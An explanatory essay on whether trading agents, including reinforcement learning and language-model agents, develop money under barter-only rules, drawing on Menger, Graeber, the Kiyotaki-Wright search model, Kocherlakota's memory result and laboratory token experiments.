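# Will Learning Agents Invent Their Own Currencies When Only Barter Is Allowed?

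## Barter, money and what a barter-only rule forbids

Barter is the direct exchange of goods or services for other goods or services, without money. Some markets, games and computer simulations allow only barter. Participants can swap what they hold, but the designer gives them no currency. They may still start using one of the goods as money.

A has apples and wants bread, B has bread and wants cloth, and C has cloth and wants apples. If any two of them meet, one will refuse to swap. B, for instance, has the bread A wants but has no use for A's apples. They lack a double coincidence of wants, in which each trader holds what the other wants. The English economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875) that barter needs "a double coincidence, which will rarely happen".

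A can solve the problem by trading apples for C's cloth. A does not want cloth, but B does, so A then trades it to B for bread. After two swaps, all three have what they wanted. Accepting a good one does not want in order to trade it later is called indirect exchange. B could instead have taken A's apples and traded them to C, or C could have taken B's bread and traded it to A. Any of the three goods could therefore be the one traded twice, depending on who makes the first move.

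A single indirect trade does not make cloth money, but if most traders in a market of hundreds accept cloth because they expect others to accept it, cloth is a medium of exchange. If some people still wear it, it is a commodity money. If the traders had instead settled on painted pebbles with no other use, the pebbles would be token money, which economists call fiat money.

A promise can also serve as a medium of exchange. Wilson (2026) gives the example of someone who wants a storage jar while the grain to pay for it is still growing, and who offers an IOU for a bushel at harvest. This IOU is credit between two people, and it becomes money when third parties accept it. In the three-trader case, B could give A bread for a written promise of apples, then trade the promise to C for cloth. C would collect the apples from A, so no good would change hands more than once.

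### What the rule can mean

"Barter only" sounds like one rule, but designers use it for at least five, and they differ in what they stop.

| Form of the rule | What it rules out | Can traders still use a good as money? |
|---|---|---|
| No currency object exists | Official coins, points or balances | Yes |
| Only listed goods may be swapped | Outside objects, and IOUs unless they are on the list | Yes, any listed good |
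| Every swap must be atomic (both goods change hands at once or neither does) | One side delivering first and waiting | Yes, through two atomic swaps in a row |
| No promises | IOUs and other credit | Yes |
| No good may be resold | Trading on what one has received | No, if the designer can trace the units |

The first four, even combined, allow A's detour through cloth. Jevons separated barter from buying and selling by intention. In barter, people give what they do not want for what they do. In sale and purchase, one of the two articles is "intended to be held only for a short time" before a second exchange. You cannot tell the intention from a single swap. C's cloth for A's apples looks the same in the log whether A plans to wear the cloth or trade it away by the afternoon. Preventing indirect exchange therefore takes a rule about what happens to a good after a swap, because a rule about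 individual swaps cannot distinguish the two cases.

Such a rule is hard to write. If A already owned some cloth, A could give B the old cloth and keep C's, and no unit would be traded twice. To catch this, the designer would have to compare everything a trader receives with everything the trader later gives away. A ban on reselling one good, say cloth, would presumably lead traders to use another good instead.

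A trader who takes cloth in order to pass it on, where resale is legal, follows the rule in every swap, even if the designer hoped never to see a currency. A trader who writes an IOU where promises are forbidden breaks the rule, as does one who settles up through a side payment, meaning something of value passed outside the rules of the mechanism. A search for violations can therefore catch forbidden IOUs and side payments, but it will miss the trader who legally passes on cloth.

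### Where such rules occur, and who trades under them

Barter-only rules exist for different reasons. Kidney exchange programmes match patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them, and they use swaps because most countries outlaw payment for organs. A transplanted kidney cannot go to anyone else, so nobody has to enforce the no-resale rule, and the programmes handle the A-B-C circle by arranging all the swaps together through a clearinghouse. Prisons keep cash from inmates to limit debt, bribery and smuggling, and inmates have famously used cigarettes as money instead. BitTorrent, a protocol for sharing large files, has computers upload mainly to those that upload to them, so nobody has to keep accounts. Game developers sometimes leave out a currency, or restrict trade, to stop players from selling items for real money. Researchers may leave money out of trading simulations to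 keep them simple, or to see whether it emerges on its own.

The traders in a simulation are often programs, such as reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. These agents typically start with no notion of trade or money. If one is in A's position, and bread brings a reward of 1 and cloth brings nothing, the first swap earns nothing and the payoff comes a step later. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values a reward one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the cloth is worth 0.9 if B is certain to accept it at the next step. It is worth 0.45 if B accepts half the time and the cloth is otherwise useless. Any penalty for storing cloth reduces these values. The agent also has to make the second swap by chance before it can learn that the first is worthwhile.

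A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that acts through messages and tools. Its knowledge comes from human text, which often discusses coins, debts and the use of cigarettes as money in prisons, and very probably includes the work of the economists discussed below. Such an agent could therefore propose indirect exchange in its first message, without having to discover it by trial and error. It could also write "I'll owe you two apples" in a channel that the designer meant for haggling, which makes a ban on promises much harder to enforce than it would be among agents that can only accept or refuse a swap.

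### How barter might turn into money

The classic explanation of money, given by the Austrian economist Carl Menger in *On the Origins of Money* (1892), starts with the same circle of three traders. Menger remarked that "under a rule of mere barter" the exchange would generally not take place. He wanted to explain why people hand over useful things for metal disks that seem to have no use. He rejected the usual answer, that a ruler or a general agreement had established the practice, because he thought such a momentous event would have left some record and he knew of none.

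Menger's own answer rests on saleableness, roughly how easily an owner can sell a good at any convenient time without taking a loss. An owner can resell corn or cotton on an organised market for a few pence less than it cost. Someone who must sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit writings in a hurry will lose far more. Saleableness depends on how many people want the good and what they can pay, on how scarce and divisible it is, and on how well it keeps and travels. It also depends on political and social limits on trading the good, and a designer's rule would be one of these limits.

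In Menger's account, a trader whose goods few people want accepts something more saleable, which he can more easily exchange for what he needs. Only a few traders see the advantage at first, but others watch them succeed and copy them until the practice becomes a habit. Each new trader who accepts the good makes it easier to pass on, so its lead in saleability grows until it seems different in kind from other goods. Nobody has to intend to create a currency. The state can improve money once it exists, for example by minting coins. Menger allowed that legislation could in principle create a medium of exchange, but he did not think money had mainly arisen that way.

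Ludwig von Mises adopted this account in *The Theory of Money and Credit* but was stricter about motive. He argued that individuals don't trade indirectly just because no trade could happen otherwise. A trader does so only when the good he receives is more marketable than the one he gives up. The three-trader case fits this rather awkwardly. Each good has exactly one taker, so none is more marketable in general, and A gains from holding cloth only because B in particular wants it. Menger's mechanism needs either goods that differ somewhat in marketability or traders who know a lot about one another.

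Jevons was more interested in what goes wrong without money. He described how Mademoiselle Zélie, a Paris singer, gave a concert in the Society Islands for a third of the receipts. She received three pigs, twenty-three turkeys, forty-four chickens, five thousand coconuts and a quantity of fruit, much of which was fed to the animals. In the Malay Archipelago, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace sometimes went without dinner because he had nothing the fish seller wanted. It helped to keep a stock of knives, cloth, arrack (a spirit) and sago cakes, in case the seller would accept one of them. Keeping goods in order to trade them away is a first step towards indirect exchange.

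Finding a willing partner was the first of Jevons's three difficulties with barter. The second was the number of prices. With 100 goods there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, each with its own rate of exchange, and a trader can profit wherever the rates are inconsistent. The third was that some goods can't be usefully divided, so a tailor cannot cut up a coat to buy a loaf. Money helps with all three, but Jevons warned that one object need not serve every function of money. In the fur trade at Fort Yukon, people priced goods in beaver "skins", at two shillings each, even after coin had become common among the local population. A good can thus be the unit for prices without changing hands in each deal, so a designer who counts only what changes hands could miss this use.

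### The objection that credit came first

Many anthropologists think this history never happened. David Graeber (2011), in *On the invention of money*, argued that the economists' story starts by wrongly assuming spot trades, in which both sides must settle immediately. Neighbours have no reason to trade that way. If B does not need apples today, B can give A the bread anyway, and A will owe a favour. Without spot trades, there is no double coincidence problem for money to solve. In remarks that appear in the Levy Institute's *A Just-So Story About Money*, Graeber said that credit and debt came first and coinage thousands of years later, the reverse of the textbook order.

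Graeber relied on the anthropologist Caroline Humphrey, who wrote in 1985 that "No example of a barter economy, pure and simple, has ever been described". He said barter does occur, mostly between strangers, and that where strangers trade regularly, each side already knows what the other wants. Barter also spreads among people who are used to money and suddenly lose it, as in Russia in the 1990s or in prisoner-of-war camps. He traced the earliest recorded money, in Mesopotamia, to temple administrators who fixed the value of silver in barley to keep accounts.

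The claim that no barter economy has ever existed is weaker than it sounds. The economist Georgy Ganev checked the sources in *Has the Barter Theory of the Origins of Money Been Rejected?* (2025) and found that Humphrey's article is a study of one Himalayan people, the Lhomi, who had used money and then fallen back on barter, rather than a survey. Humphrey writes "never" but within a page says "very rare", and the work she cites for this names three regions where systems of barter may have existed. Ganev adds that the barter theory only needs some people to have made some direct swaps, which Graeber grants, rather than a whole economy run on barter.

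The two sides may be able to agree about trade between strangers. In *The Trade Theory of Money*, the archaeologist Mikael Fauvelle (2025) accepts that credit and reciprocity govern exchange inside most small communities, but points out that they work badly between travellers who may never meet again. His best example is the shell beads of western North America, which indigenous societies used as money for over a thousand years before European contact, with no state to impose them. Islanders off southern California made them by the million, and in 1792 a Spanish observer described the Chumash measuring strings of them around the wrist and hand. Accounts like his document how people used the beads, but the claim that this use began in long-distance trade is a reasonable inference from archaeology.

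The argument between Graeber and Menger matters very little to someone running a barter-only system. Even if Graeber is right about villages, a simulation can impose the spot trade he considered so unrealistic. If the rules also forbid promises and pair agents anonymously, agents can't run up favours with one another, and they face the full double coincidence problem. If the rules leave room for favours, Graeber's villagers may be a better guide than Menger's merchants. Even if Menger is right, that doesn't settle whether a particular set of agents will invent a currency, because they may lack both the time his process takes and the ability to notice what works for other traders.

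Ferraciolli and Araújo (2025), in *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money*, ask how far a formal model, "primarily logical instead of historical", can explain an institution. This is a real difficulty for anyone using a model to explain ancient Sumer, but much less of one for a designer, whose agents operate under the model's assumptions.

Graeber set the prison camps aside as evidence about the history of money because people who already know money cannot be said to invent it. But language-model agents also enter a barter-only market with knowledge of money, so the camps are probably their closest human parallel. Reinforcement learning agents that start from nothing have no such parallel in either the camps or the villages.

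## When a currency would pay: the search model of money

Traders of any kind have little reason to invent a currency that would not help them. A designer can often calculate in advance whether a currency would help, which is easier than predicting whether the traders will notice that it would. Menger's account is not enough for this calculation, because he never quantified how much more saleable a good must be before it is worth carrying.

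*On Money as a Medium of Exchange* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1989) models trade as search. People spend time looking for trading partners, and they may accept a good they do not want because it shortens the search. The model neither requires traders to use money nor designates any good as money in advance.

### Three traders and three goods

The setting is again the circle of A, B and C, but each letter now stands for a third of a very large population. The literature refers to the traders and goods by number, so the table gives both sets of names.

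| Trader | Makes | Wants | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Apples (good 2) | Bread (good 1) | Type 1 |
| C | Cloth (good 3) | Apples (good 2) | Type 2 |
| B | Bread (good 1) | Cloth (good 3) | Type 3 |

At each time step, every trader meets one other at random, who is equally likely to be an A, a B or a C. If both agree, they swap one unit for one unit. They will almost certainly never meet again, so neither can expect a favour to be returned.

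Each trader can store exactly one unit, and pays a storage cost at every step that depends on the good. Someone who obtains the good they want consumes it at once, which is worth u, and immediately makes a new unit of their own product for free. The discount factor is written β. Suppose that bread is the cheapest good to store, apples come next and cloth is the dearest. (Nothing spoils in this model, so it may help to imagine very bulky cloth.)

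As before, nobody would trade if everyone accepted only the good they want. Each trader's only real decision is therefore whether to swap their own product for the third good, which they neither make nor want.

The decision is easy for C and B. A C who swaps cloth for bread has lower storage costs, and bread is at least as easy to exchange for apples as cloth is. A B who swapped bread for apples would have higher storage costs and would not find cloth any sooner. Only A faces a dilemma, because cloth costs more to store than apples, but every B wants cloth and has bread to give for it.

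### When the dearest good is worth taking

Suppose an A holding apples meets a C holding cloth. The C will certainly agree to swap, since C wants apples. Should A?

Let p be the share of Cs who hold cloth, so that the remaining 1 − p hold bread. If A keeps the apples, the only way to get bread at the next step is to meet a C who has some, because Bs refuse apples. The chance is (1 − p)/3. If A takes the cloth, any B will do, and the chance is 1/3. Cloth therefore raises A's chance of getting bread by p/3. The bread is worth u, one step later, so A should accept the cloth if

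storage cost of cloth − storage cost of apples < βu × p/3

In *More on money as a medium of exchange*, Kehoe, Kiyotaki and Wright (1993) state the condition as a trade-off between an extra cost now and a better chance of getting the wanted good at the next step.

It may look suspicious that a trader who lives forever needs to look only one step ahead. To check, let V(apples) and V(cloth) be the value to A of holding each good, counting everything that follows. Let D be V(cloth) − V(apples), and let s be the probability that A accepts cloth when a C offers it. Then

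V(apples) = −(cost of apples) + β × [V(apples) + (p/3) × s × D + ((1 − p)/3) × u]

V(cloth) = −(cost of cloth) + β × [V(cloth) + (1/3) × (u − D)]

The last term is u − D because an A who trades cloth for bread consumes the bread and is back to holding apples. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

D × [1 − β + β(1 + ps)/3] = βu × p/3 − (cost of cloth − cost of apples)

The bracket on the left is always positive, so D has the same sign as the right-hand side. The one-step comparison therefore gives the correct answer for the whole future.

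The remaining unknown, p, depends on what the As do. If As refuse cloth, they always have apples. A C with cloth trades it for bread on meeting a B, and a C with bread trades it for apples (and then has new cloth) on meeting an A. Each meeting has a 1/3 chance of happening, so half the Cs hold cloth at any time and p = 0.5.

If As accept cloth, some of them are carrying it and have no apples to sell, and Cs take longer to get rid of their bread. Let q be the share of As who hold apples. For the shares to stay constant, the number of As taking cloth must equal the number trading it away, so qp = 1 − q. The same balance for the Cs gives p = (1 − p)q. Together these give p² + 2p − 1 = 0, so p = √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and q is about 0.707.

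An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no trader gains by changing only their own strategy. If u = 100 and β = 0.9, then βu/3 = 30. Refusing cloth is then an equilibrium if its extra storage cost is above 30 × 0.5 = 15, and accepting it is an equilibrium if the extra cost is below 30 × 0.414, or about 12.4.

When storage costs are 1 for bread, 2 for apples and 20 for cloth, As refuse cloth because it costs 18 more to store than apples. Bread is the only money, and only the Cs act as middlemen, taking bread from Bs and trading it to As for apples. Everyone follows the fundamental strategy, which is to accept an unwanted good only if it is cheaper to store than the good one holds. An A's prospects work out to 130 with apples and 122.5 with cloth, so an A who took cloth would lose 7.5.

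If the storage cost of cloth falls to 12 and nothing else changes, the extra cost is 10, and the As accept cloth. The Cs still carry bread from Bs to As, but the As now also carry cloth from Cs to Bs, so both goods circulate as money. Accepting cloth raises an A's prospects from about 161.5 to about 166.1. The As are following the speculative strategy, which means accepting a good that costs more to store because it is easier to trade away. This is the detour through cloth that A took in the original example.

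Between the two cutoffs, the As cannot all accept cloth or all refuse it in equilibrium. Suppose the extra cost is 13.5. If all As refuse cloth, half the Cs are left holding it, so bread is hard to get from them and an A would do better to accept. If all As accept, more of the Cs have bread to sell for apples, and an A would do better to refuse. Kehoe and colleagues showed that there is still an equilibrium where only some As accept, about half of them at this cost according to their formula.

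In Menger's account, each trader who accepts a good makes it more attractive to the next. This part of the model has the opposite effect. The Bs want cloth whatever the As do, so having more As accept it doesn't give them more people to trade it to. Instead, each A who accepts cloth makes the detour slightly less necessary for the other As. Menger's process requires a good whose acceptance depends on other people accepting it too.

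### The same costs can support different currencies

Storage costs don't always determine which goods become money. If we swap the storage costs of apples and bread in the last example, so that apples cost 1, bread 2 and cloth 12, there are now two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning that all traders of a kind do the same thing.

In the fundamental equilibrium, type A agents keep their apples, type C agents accept bread, and type B agents accept apples because apples are cheaper to store than bread. Apples and bread are the money. In the speculative equilibrium, type A agents accept cloth and type B agents refuse apples, so bread and cloth are the money, even though apples are the cheapest good to store.

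Each pattern supports itself. When As carry cloth, a B holding bread can buy cloth from them as well as from Cs, and a B who swapped the bread for apples would lose those customers. That B would lose about 8.8 per step in sales and save only 1 in storage. When Bs refuse apples, As have to find another way to get bread, and cloth is worth the extra 11. If Bs accept apples, As have no use for cloth. *Liquidity*, a survey of this literature by Lagos, Rocheteau and Wright (2017), concludes that fundamentals such as storage costs do not necessarily fix the pattern of exchange. When they don't, the choice of money is a convention, one of several workable patterns that people follow because others follow it.

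For a designer, the object with the lowest storage cost is still a sensible first guess at what will become the currency. In *Existence of Steady States With Positive Consumption in the Kiyotaki-Wright Model* (1991), the economists S. Rao Aiyagari and Neil Wallace extended the model to any number of goods and proved that there is always a steady state in which everyone accepts an object with the lowest storage cost. There can also be steady states in which not everyone does, as the example shows.

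### A token that nobody wants

In the first model, every good is eventually consumed. *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1993) uses a simpler version to study token money, such as the painted pebbles. There are many goods, and x is both the chance that a random trader wants any given good and the chance that a random trader has something you want. Wants are independent, and each trader carries either one good or one token.

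When x = 0.1, one in ten people you meet has what you want, and one in ten of those also wants what you have. You can barter in one meeting in 100, so a trade takes 100 meetings on average.

Suppose half the traders hold tokens and everyone accepts them. To sell your good, you need to meet a token holder who wants it. The chance is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so selling takes 20 meetings on average. To buy, you need to meet someone who holds a good you want rather than a token, which takes another 20. Trading through the token therefore takes 40 meetings instead of 100, because neither the sale nor the purchase needs a double coincidence.

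The comparison slightly overstates the token's advantage, because a trader carrying a token is not carrying a good. A fairer measure is how often people consume. Under pure barter, 1% of traders get something they want in each round of meetings. When half of them hold tokens, 0.25% do so by barter and 2.5% by paying with a token, for a total of 2.75%. The advantage shrinks as wants overlap more. At x = 1/3 the two systems are equal, and above that, people would consume less often with this many tokens than under pure barter.

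None of this helps an individual trader unless others will take the token. Let Π be the probability that they do. If you keep your good, you can get what you want by meeting someone who holds a good, has the one you want, and wants yours. The chance of this is 0.5 × x × x. If you hold a token, the chance of getting what you want is 0.5 × x × Π. Only the last factor differs, so accepting the token is better if Π is greater than x, worse if Π is less than x, and makes no difference if they are equal.

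With x = 0.1, a token is worth taking if 15% of traders accept it, but not if only 5% do. At 15%, everyone else should accept it too, which pushes Π up to 1. At 5%, everyone should refuse it, and Π falls to 0. Acceptance therefore snowballs as Menger described, but only if it starts above 0.1. Π = 0.1 is also an equilibrium, though any small drift in acceptance would give traders a reason to move away from it.

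A useless token always has an equilibrium in which nobody accepts it. If nobody else accepts pebbles, Π is 0 and anyone who trades a good for a pebble is stuck with it, so refusing is the best response. This is true however much the group would gain from using pebbles, because no individual can bring about the gain alone. A designer who calculates that a token would cut waiting times by more than half has shown that a currency could last, but not that one will start.

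### What effort and usefulness change

The threshold of x assumes that making a good costs nothing. Peter Rupert and three colleagues add a production cost in a primer in the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Economic Review* (2000). Let c be the cost of making a good when a buyer turns up, and let r be the rate at which traders discount the future per meeting, so that the discount factor is 1/(1 + r). If a share M of traders hold tokens, and everyone has one meeting per step, their equations give the threshold

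Π* = x + rc / [x(1 − M)(u − c)]

The new term appears because the seller works now and is paid in something useful only later. If x = 0.1, M = 0.5, u = 2 and c = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the threshold from 0.1 to about 0.3, so traders must be considerably more confident that others will accept the token. A discount factor of 0.95 raises it to about 1.15. Since a probability can't exceed 1, traders would then refuse the token even if they were sure that everyone else accepted it. They would still barter, because barter gives them a good they want immediately. A designer could therefore make it impossible for a token to circulate just by giving the agents a lower discount factor.

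Rupert and colleagues also let a token give its holder a small benefit at every step, or impose a storage cost. The token never circulates if the cost is so high that nobody accepts it or the benefit so large that nobody spends it, but it can still circulate with a modest storage cost. Kiyotaki and Wright likewise proved, in *A Contribution to the Pure Theory of Money* (1989), that a useless token can keep its value despite storage costs, transaction costs and taxes on using it. A small fee may therefore fail to remove an established currency.

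In between, there is a range in which circulation is the only equilibrium. In the version of the model where people holding the object can still make and barter goods, keeping the object forever must be worth more than the effort of making a good, but less than consuming a good one wants. Everyone then accepts the object, because it is worth the effort even if nobody else ever takes it, and everyone is willing to spend it on a good they want.

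This seems to me the theory's most awkward result for a barter-only system. The good that is hardest to keep from becoming money is an ordinary one that everybody finds mildly useful, so banning worthless tokens would not affect it.

### Which equilibrium traders reach

The existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that traders will reach it. In work that Lagos and colleagues survey, Wright (1995) let the mix of traders evolve, with the more successful types becoming more common through imitation or reproduction. In the first numerical case above, where cloth has a very high storage cost, a B's prospects are worth 140, an A's 130 and a C's at most 80, so the number of Bs grows. Each A then meets Bs more often, which makes cloth more useful to As, and eventually they start to accept it. Wright found that when bread has the lowest storage cost and cloth the highest, every starting mix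 evolves into one where the speculative equilibrium is the only equilibrium. A designer who lets agents choose what to produce should therefore not assume that the good with the lowest storage cost will remain the only money.

Changing how traders meet can have the opposite effect. Random pairing has drawn criticism because people who want bread usually go to a baker. Corbae, Temzelides and Wright (2003), also in the survey by Lagos and colleagues, let traders choose whom to meet. With equal numbers of each kind of trader and the same order of storage costs, they found only one equilibrium within the class they studied, in which bread is the only money. Cs collect bread from Bs while As wait, then deliver it to As at the next step. Because the delivery is certain, As have no reason to carry cloth as insurance against unlucky meetings.

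For some storage costs between the two cutoffs, Kehoe and colleagues constructed equilibria in which the As' willingness to take cloth rises and falls forever, even though the goods and traders stay the same. Later results make such cycles look less important. *A Dynamic Analysis of Nash Equilibria in Search Models with Fiat Money* (Bonetto and Iacopetta, 2018) cites Oberfield and Trachter's finding that cycles tend to disappear as meetings become more frequent, and Renero's proof that no starting point leads to a steady state in which traders randomise.

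Bonetto and Iacopetta added a token to the three-good circle and computed how acceptance changes from a given starting distribution of goods. Before everyone accepts the token, an economy can go through a phase in which only some traders prefer it to every good, depending on how easy the other goods are to trade at the time. Partial acceptance early in a run is therefore weak evidence that a currency has failed to catch on.

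All these traders, except those in Wright's evolving populations, know the equilibrium they are in and respond to it perfectly. Experimenters have tested whether people and simple programs can learn these strategies from experience.

### Why simple markets route trade through one good

Another argument for money does not depend on what traders want or expect. Dubey, Sahi and Shubik (2015), in *Money as Minimal Complexity*, considered central exchange mechanisms in which traders may offer certain goods for certain others, and in which some chain of trades leads from any good to any other. They measured complexity in two ways: how many trades it takes to turn one good into another in the worst case, and how many market totals a trader must know to work out the rate. They proved that with more than three goods, only three designs are minimal, meaning that no other design does at least as well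 on both measures and better on one. A market for every pair needs one trade but, with m goods, up to m(m − 1) totals, which is 9,900 for 100 goods. Arranging the goods in a ring needs only two totals but up to m − 1 trades. Routing everything through one good needs two trades and four totals, however many goods there are. If both measures matter at all, the single-good design is the least complex once there are enough goods. Six are enough if the measures matter equally, and 22 if each has at least a tenth of the weight. A companion paper, *Graphical Exchange Mechanisms* (2015), derived the same three designs from more general conditions of fairness and convenience. The theorem compares mechanisms and does not predict what traders will do or which good will be chosen. It is most relevant to people who design the markets, since they may create a money by keeping the list of permitted pairs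 short.

### What a designer has to estimate

The number of goods matters mainly through its effect on x. If each trader wants one good out of N, and all are equally common, x is 1/N. Barter then takes N² meetings on average, and trading with a universally accepted token held by half the traders takes 4N. With 100 goods, that is 10,000 meetings for barter and 400 with the token. With three goods, it is 9 and 12, so a token would save no time.

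Those figures assume independent wants, which a designer should check. In the circle of As, Bs and Cs, no two traders ever want each other's goods, even though a random trader wants a given good one time in three. Rupert and colleagues define y as the share of cases in which, when one trader wants what another has, the want also runs the other way. When making goods is free, a token is worth taking only if its acceptance exceeds y, which equals x only if wants are independent. Barter therefore works well when y is close to 1, and a currency adds little. If y is close to 0, even a little acceptance makes a token worth taking. In a simulation, the designer can usually compute y from the agents' reward functions before running it.

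The value of a good's acceptability depends on how traders meet. Random, anonymous pairing makes acceptability valuable because traders cannot go straight to the person who has what they want. Searchable listings reduce that value, and a clearinghouse can remove it. Repeated meetings between the same traders can make credit an alternative to money. *The Art of Monetary Theory* (Lagos, Rocheteau and Wright, 2014) shows that money is unnecessary if record-keeping is good enough to support credit.

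Storage cost should include anything an agent gives up by holding a good, such as a penalty per step, spoilage, or an inventory slot it could have used for something else. The agent's choice depends on how the difference in storage cost between the candidate currency and the good it already holds compares with the value of getting the wanted good sooner. A designer can put these numbers into the inequality for A, but has to recalculate the chances of trade if there are more goods or the groups differ in size.

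The horizon has two parts, the discount factor and the length of a run. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 in the three-good example reduces the cutoffs for the extra cost of cloth from 12.4 and 15 to about 6.9 and 8.3, so As would no longer accept cloth at an extra cost of 10. In a run of 10 meetings with x = 0.1, about 10% of traders would complete a barter, and about 9% would sell for a token and then buy with it. In a run of 50 meetings, the figures are about 40% and 72%. An agent that experiences only short runs may never see the token's advantage.

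A known final step is another obstacle to using useless tokens as money. Nobody should accept a token at the last meeting, so nobody should accept one at the meeting before, and so on back to the start. Cloth avoids this problem because a B will still want it at the last meeting. In a run of fixed length, fully rational agents could therefore use a commodity as money while refusing every token.

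## When records or credit make a currency unnecessary

Traders in the search model are strangers, so B has no reason to give A bread on trust. If B could count on getting cloth from someone else later in return, B could give A the bread, and the group could do without a currency. A token or a commodity money is useful only where such arrangements fail.

Economists call money essential if traders can reach better outcomes with it than without it, counting only outcomes that no trader has a reason to depart from. Jiang, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Is Money Essential?*, list three conditions that are usually needed for money to be essential. First, there must be a double-coincidence problem, or barter would be enough. Second, traders must be unable to bind themselves to future actions (limited commitment). Otherwise they would all agree to produce for anyone who asked, since each would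 expect to gain overall. Third, information about past behaviour must be imperfect. Otherwise traders could refuse to serve anyone who had refused others, and that threat could keep everyone producing. Such an arrangement is a form of credit, because people who fail to do their part lose access to future help.

A designer can sometimes remove the commitment problem by programming agents to keep their promises. If agents can break their promises, most of the argument about whether they need a currency is about information.

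### Money as a form of memory

In *Money is memory*, a 1996 staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Kocherlakota compared economies with money to economies with memory. Money in his model is a token in fixed supply. Memory means that each trader knows the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or through others. He proved that traders can achieve with memory anything they can achieve with money, but whether the reverse holds depends on the environment. Intuitively, traders who know what everyone has given and received can work out who would be holding the tokens and trade as if the tokens existed.

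Suppose the rules let the three traders give gifts, and A starts with one token. Alternatively, suppose there is no token, but a public record adds one to a trader's balance for each gift they give and subtracts one for each gift they receive.

| Step | Gift | Who then holds the token | Balances of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | B gives A bread | B | 0, 1, 0 |
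| 2 | C gives B cloth | C | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | A gives C apples | A | 1, 0, 0 |

C did not see B give A the bread, so B's evidence is the token in one system and the balance of 1 in the other. Let c be the utility a trader loses by making a good, u the utility it gains from receiving the good it wants, and β the discount factor. Each trader gives and then receives one step later, so under either system giving is worthwhile if βu is greater than c, assuming that a trader who refuses to give gets nothing at the next step. With the token, this happens because a B who refuses A has nothing to offer C, while with the record, C has to look up B's balance and turn B away if it is zero.

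Unlike a token holding, a balance can go below zero. If all three balances start at zero, the same gifts are still possible, but A is in debt, with a balance of −1, until step 3. A token system has to give someone a token before trade can start, and a trader who runs out of tokens has to stop buying.

Traders who can read a full record can also tell bad luck from bad behaviour. Judged by tokens alone, a trader who has given ten times and then needed help eleven times in a row looks the same as someone who never gave anything, because neither has any tokens left.

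Jiang and colleagues found a case where money does better than memory, and it also offers a way around the problem of a known final step. Three players have two successive meetings. In the first, Player 2 can produce for Player 1, who has a token. In the second, Player 3 can produce for Player 2. If everyone knows which meeting they are in, the token doesn't circulate, because of the final-step problem. If producers can't tell the two meetings apart, a producer who is offered the token has an even chance of being able to spend it. Accepting is then worth u/2 − c, which is positive if u is more than twice c. A complete public record would end this trade because Player 3 would know that the meeting was the last.

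In the laboratory, with u at 3 points and c at 1, producers who could not tell the meetings apart produced 52% of the time with a token and 28% without one. When they could tell the meetings apart, they produced 35% of the time with a token, and this rate fell over the session. Some subjects tried to infer which meeting they were in from how long they had waited, and an agent with access to a clock could do the same. Hiding the step counter to avoid end-of-run effects therefore also makes it easier for a worthless token to circulate.

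### Tokens among strangers

In *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange*, Camera and Casari (2014) chose a game in which money is not essential, to see whether people would use it anyway. Eighty students played in groups of four. In each period the computer paired them at random and made one member of each pair the seller. If the seller kept the good, both got 8 points. If the seller gave it away, the seller got 2 and the buyer got 20. Players could not identify their partners or see what happened in the other pair, and after each period there was a 93% chance of another.

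In theory, such a group can reach full cooperation without tokens or records if everyone gives until they are refused and then never gives again. A single refusal then spreads from pair to pair until all help stops. This happens quickly in a group of four, so sufficiently patient players would not risk refusing. In practice, sellers helped only 48.2% of the time.

In the other treatment, each group also had four worthless tickets, which buyers could hand over in return for help. Nobody could hold more than two. The overall rate of help barely changed, at 46.8%, but sellers helped in 61.4% of meetings where a ticket could change hands and in only 12.5% of those where it could not, because the buyer had none or the seller already had two. Tickets had largely replaced voluntary help. They also moved earnings from people who rarely helped to people who often did, which is presumably part of their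 appeal.

Where a ticket could change hands, sellers who had none helped 69.8% of the time, compared with 49.0% for sellers who already had one. This makes more sense if sellers wanted tickets to spend than if they were rewarding buyers whose tickets showed that they had helped someone before.

Camera and Casari (2013), in *Money and Trust Among Strangers*, written with Maria Bigoni, varied the size of the group. All players could see how much help there was in the group as a whole, so larger groups were no harder to monitor. A survey of this work, Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system*, gives the rates of help:

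| Group size | Without tokens | With tokens, where trade was possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 47.9% |
| 32 | 28.5% | 51.7% |

The right-hand column makes tokens look more effective than they were because it leaves out meetings in which the buyer had none. In groups of four, those were 39.5% of all meetings. Even so, help without tokens falls steadily as groups grow, unlike help for tokens.

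Tokens were harmful in pairs, where each player kept the same partner throughout. Fixed partners can return or withhold favours without tokens, and making help conditional on payment seems to have interfered with this. Informal credit of this kind also persists outside the laboratory. Kranton, in *Reciprocal Exchange*, describes gift exchange as a still widespread way to obtain goods and services, and models how self-enforcing agreements persist alongside a market that uses money.

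### Tokens against records

If Kocherlakota is right, a public record should do at least as well as tokens. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Money is more than memory*, tested this with groups of eight whose members alternated between producing and consuming. A producer who helped gave up 6 points, and a consumer who received help got 20 points instead of 4. Helping is therefore worthwhile in the long run if the discount factor is at least 6/16 = 0.375. Once the game had run for 20 periods, the chance of another was 0.75.

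One treatment had four tokens per group. Another had a balance for each player that rose automatically with each act of help and fell with each one received, as in the three-trader example. Players could see only whether a partner's balance was positive. A further treatment had both tokens and balances. Each session consisted of five games, and some sessions used people who had taken part in the same treatment before. These are the rates of help in the fifth game:

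| Treatment | New players | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 29% |
| Records | 60% | 55% |
| Tokens | 72% | 95% |
| Both | 62% | 86% |

Records helped, but tokens helped more, and people who had both used the tokens and ignored the records.

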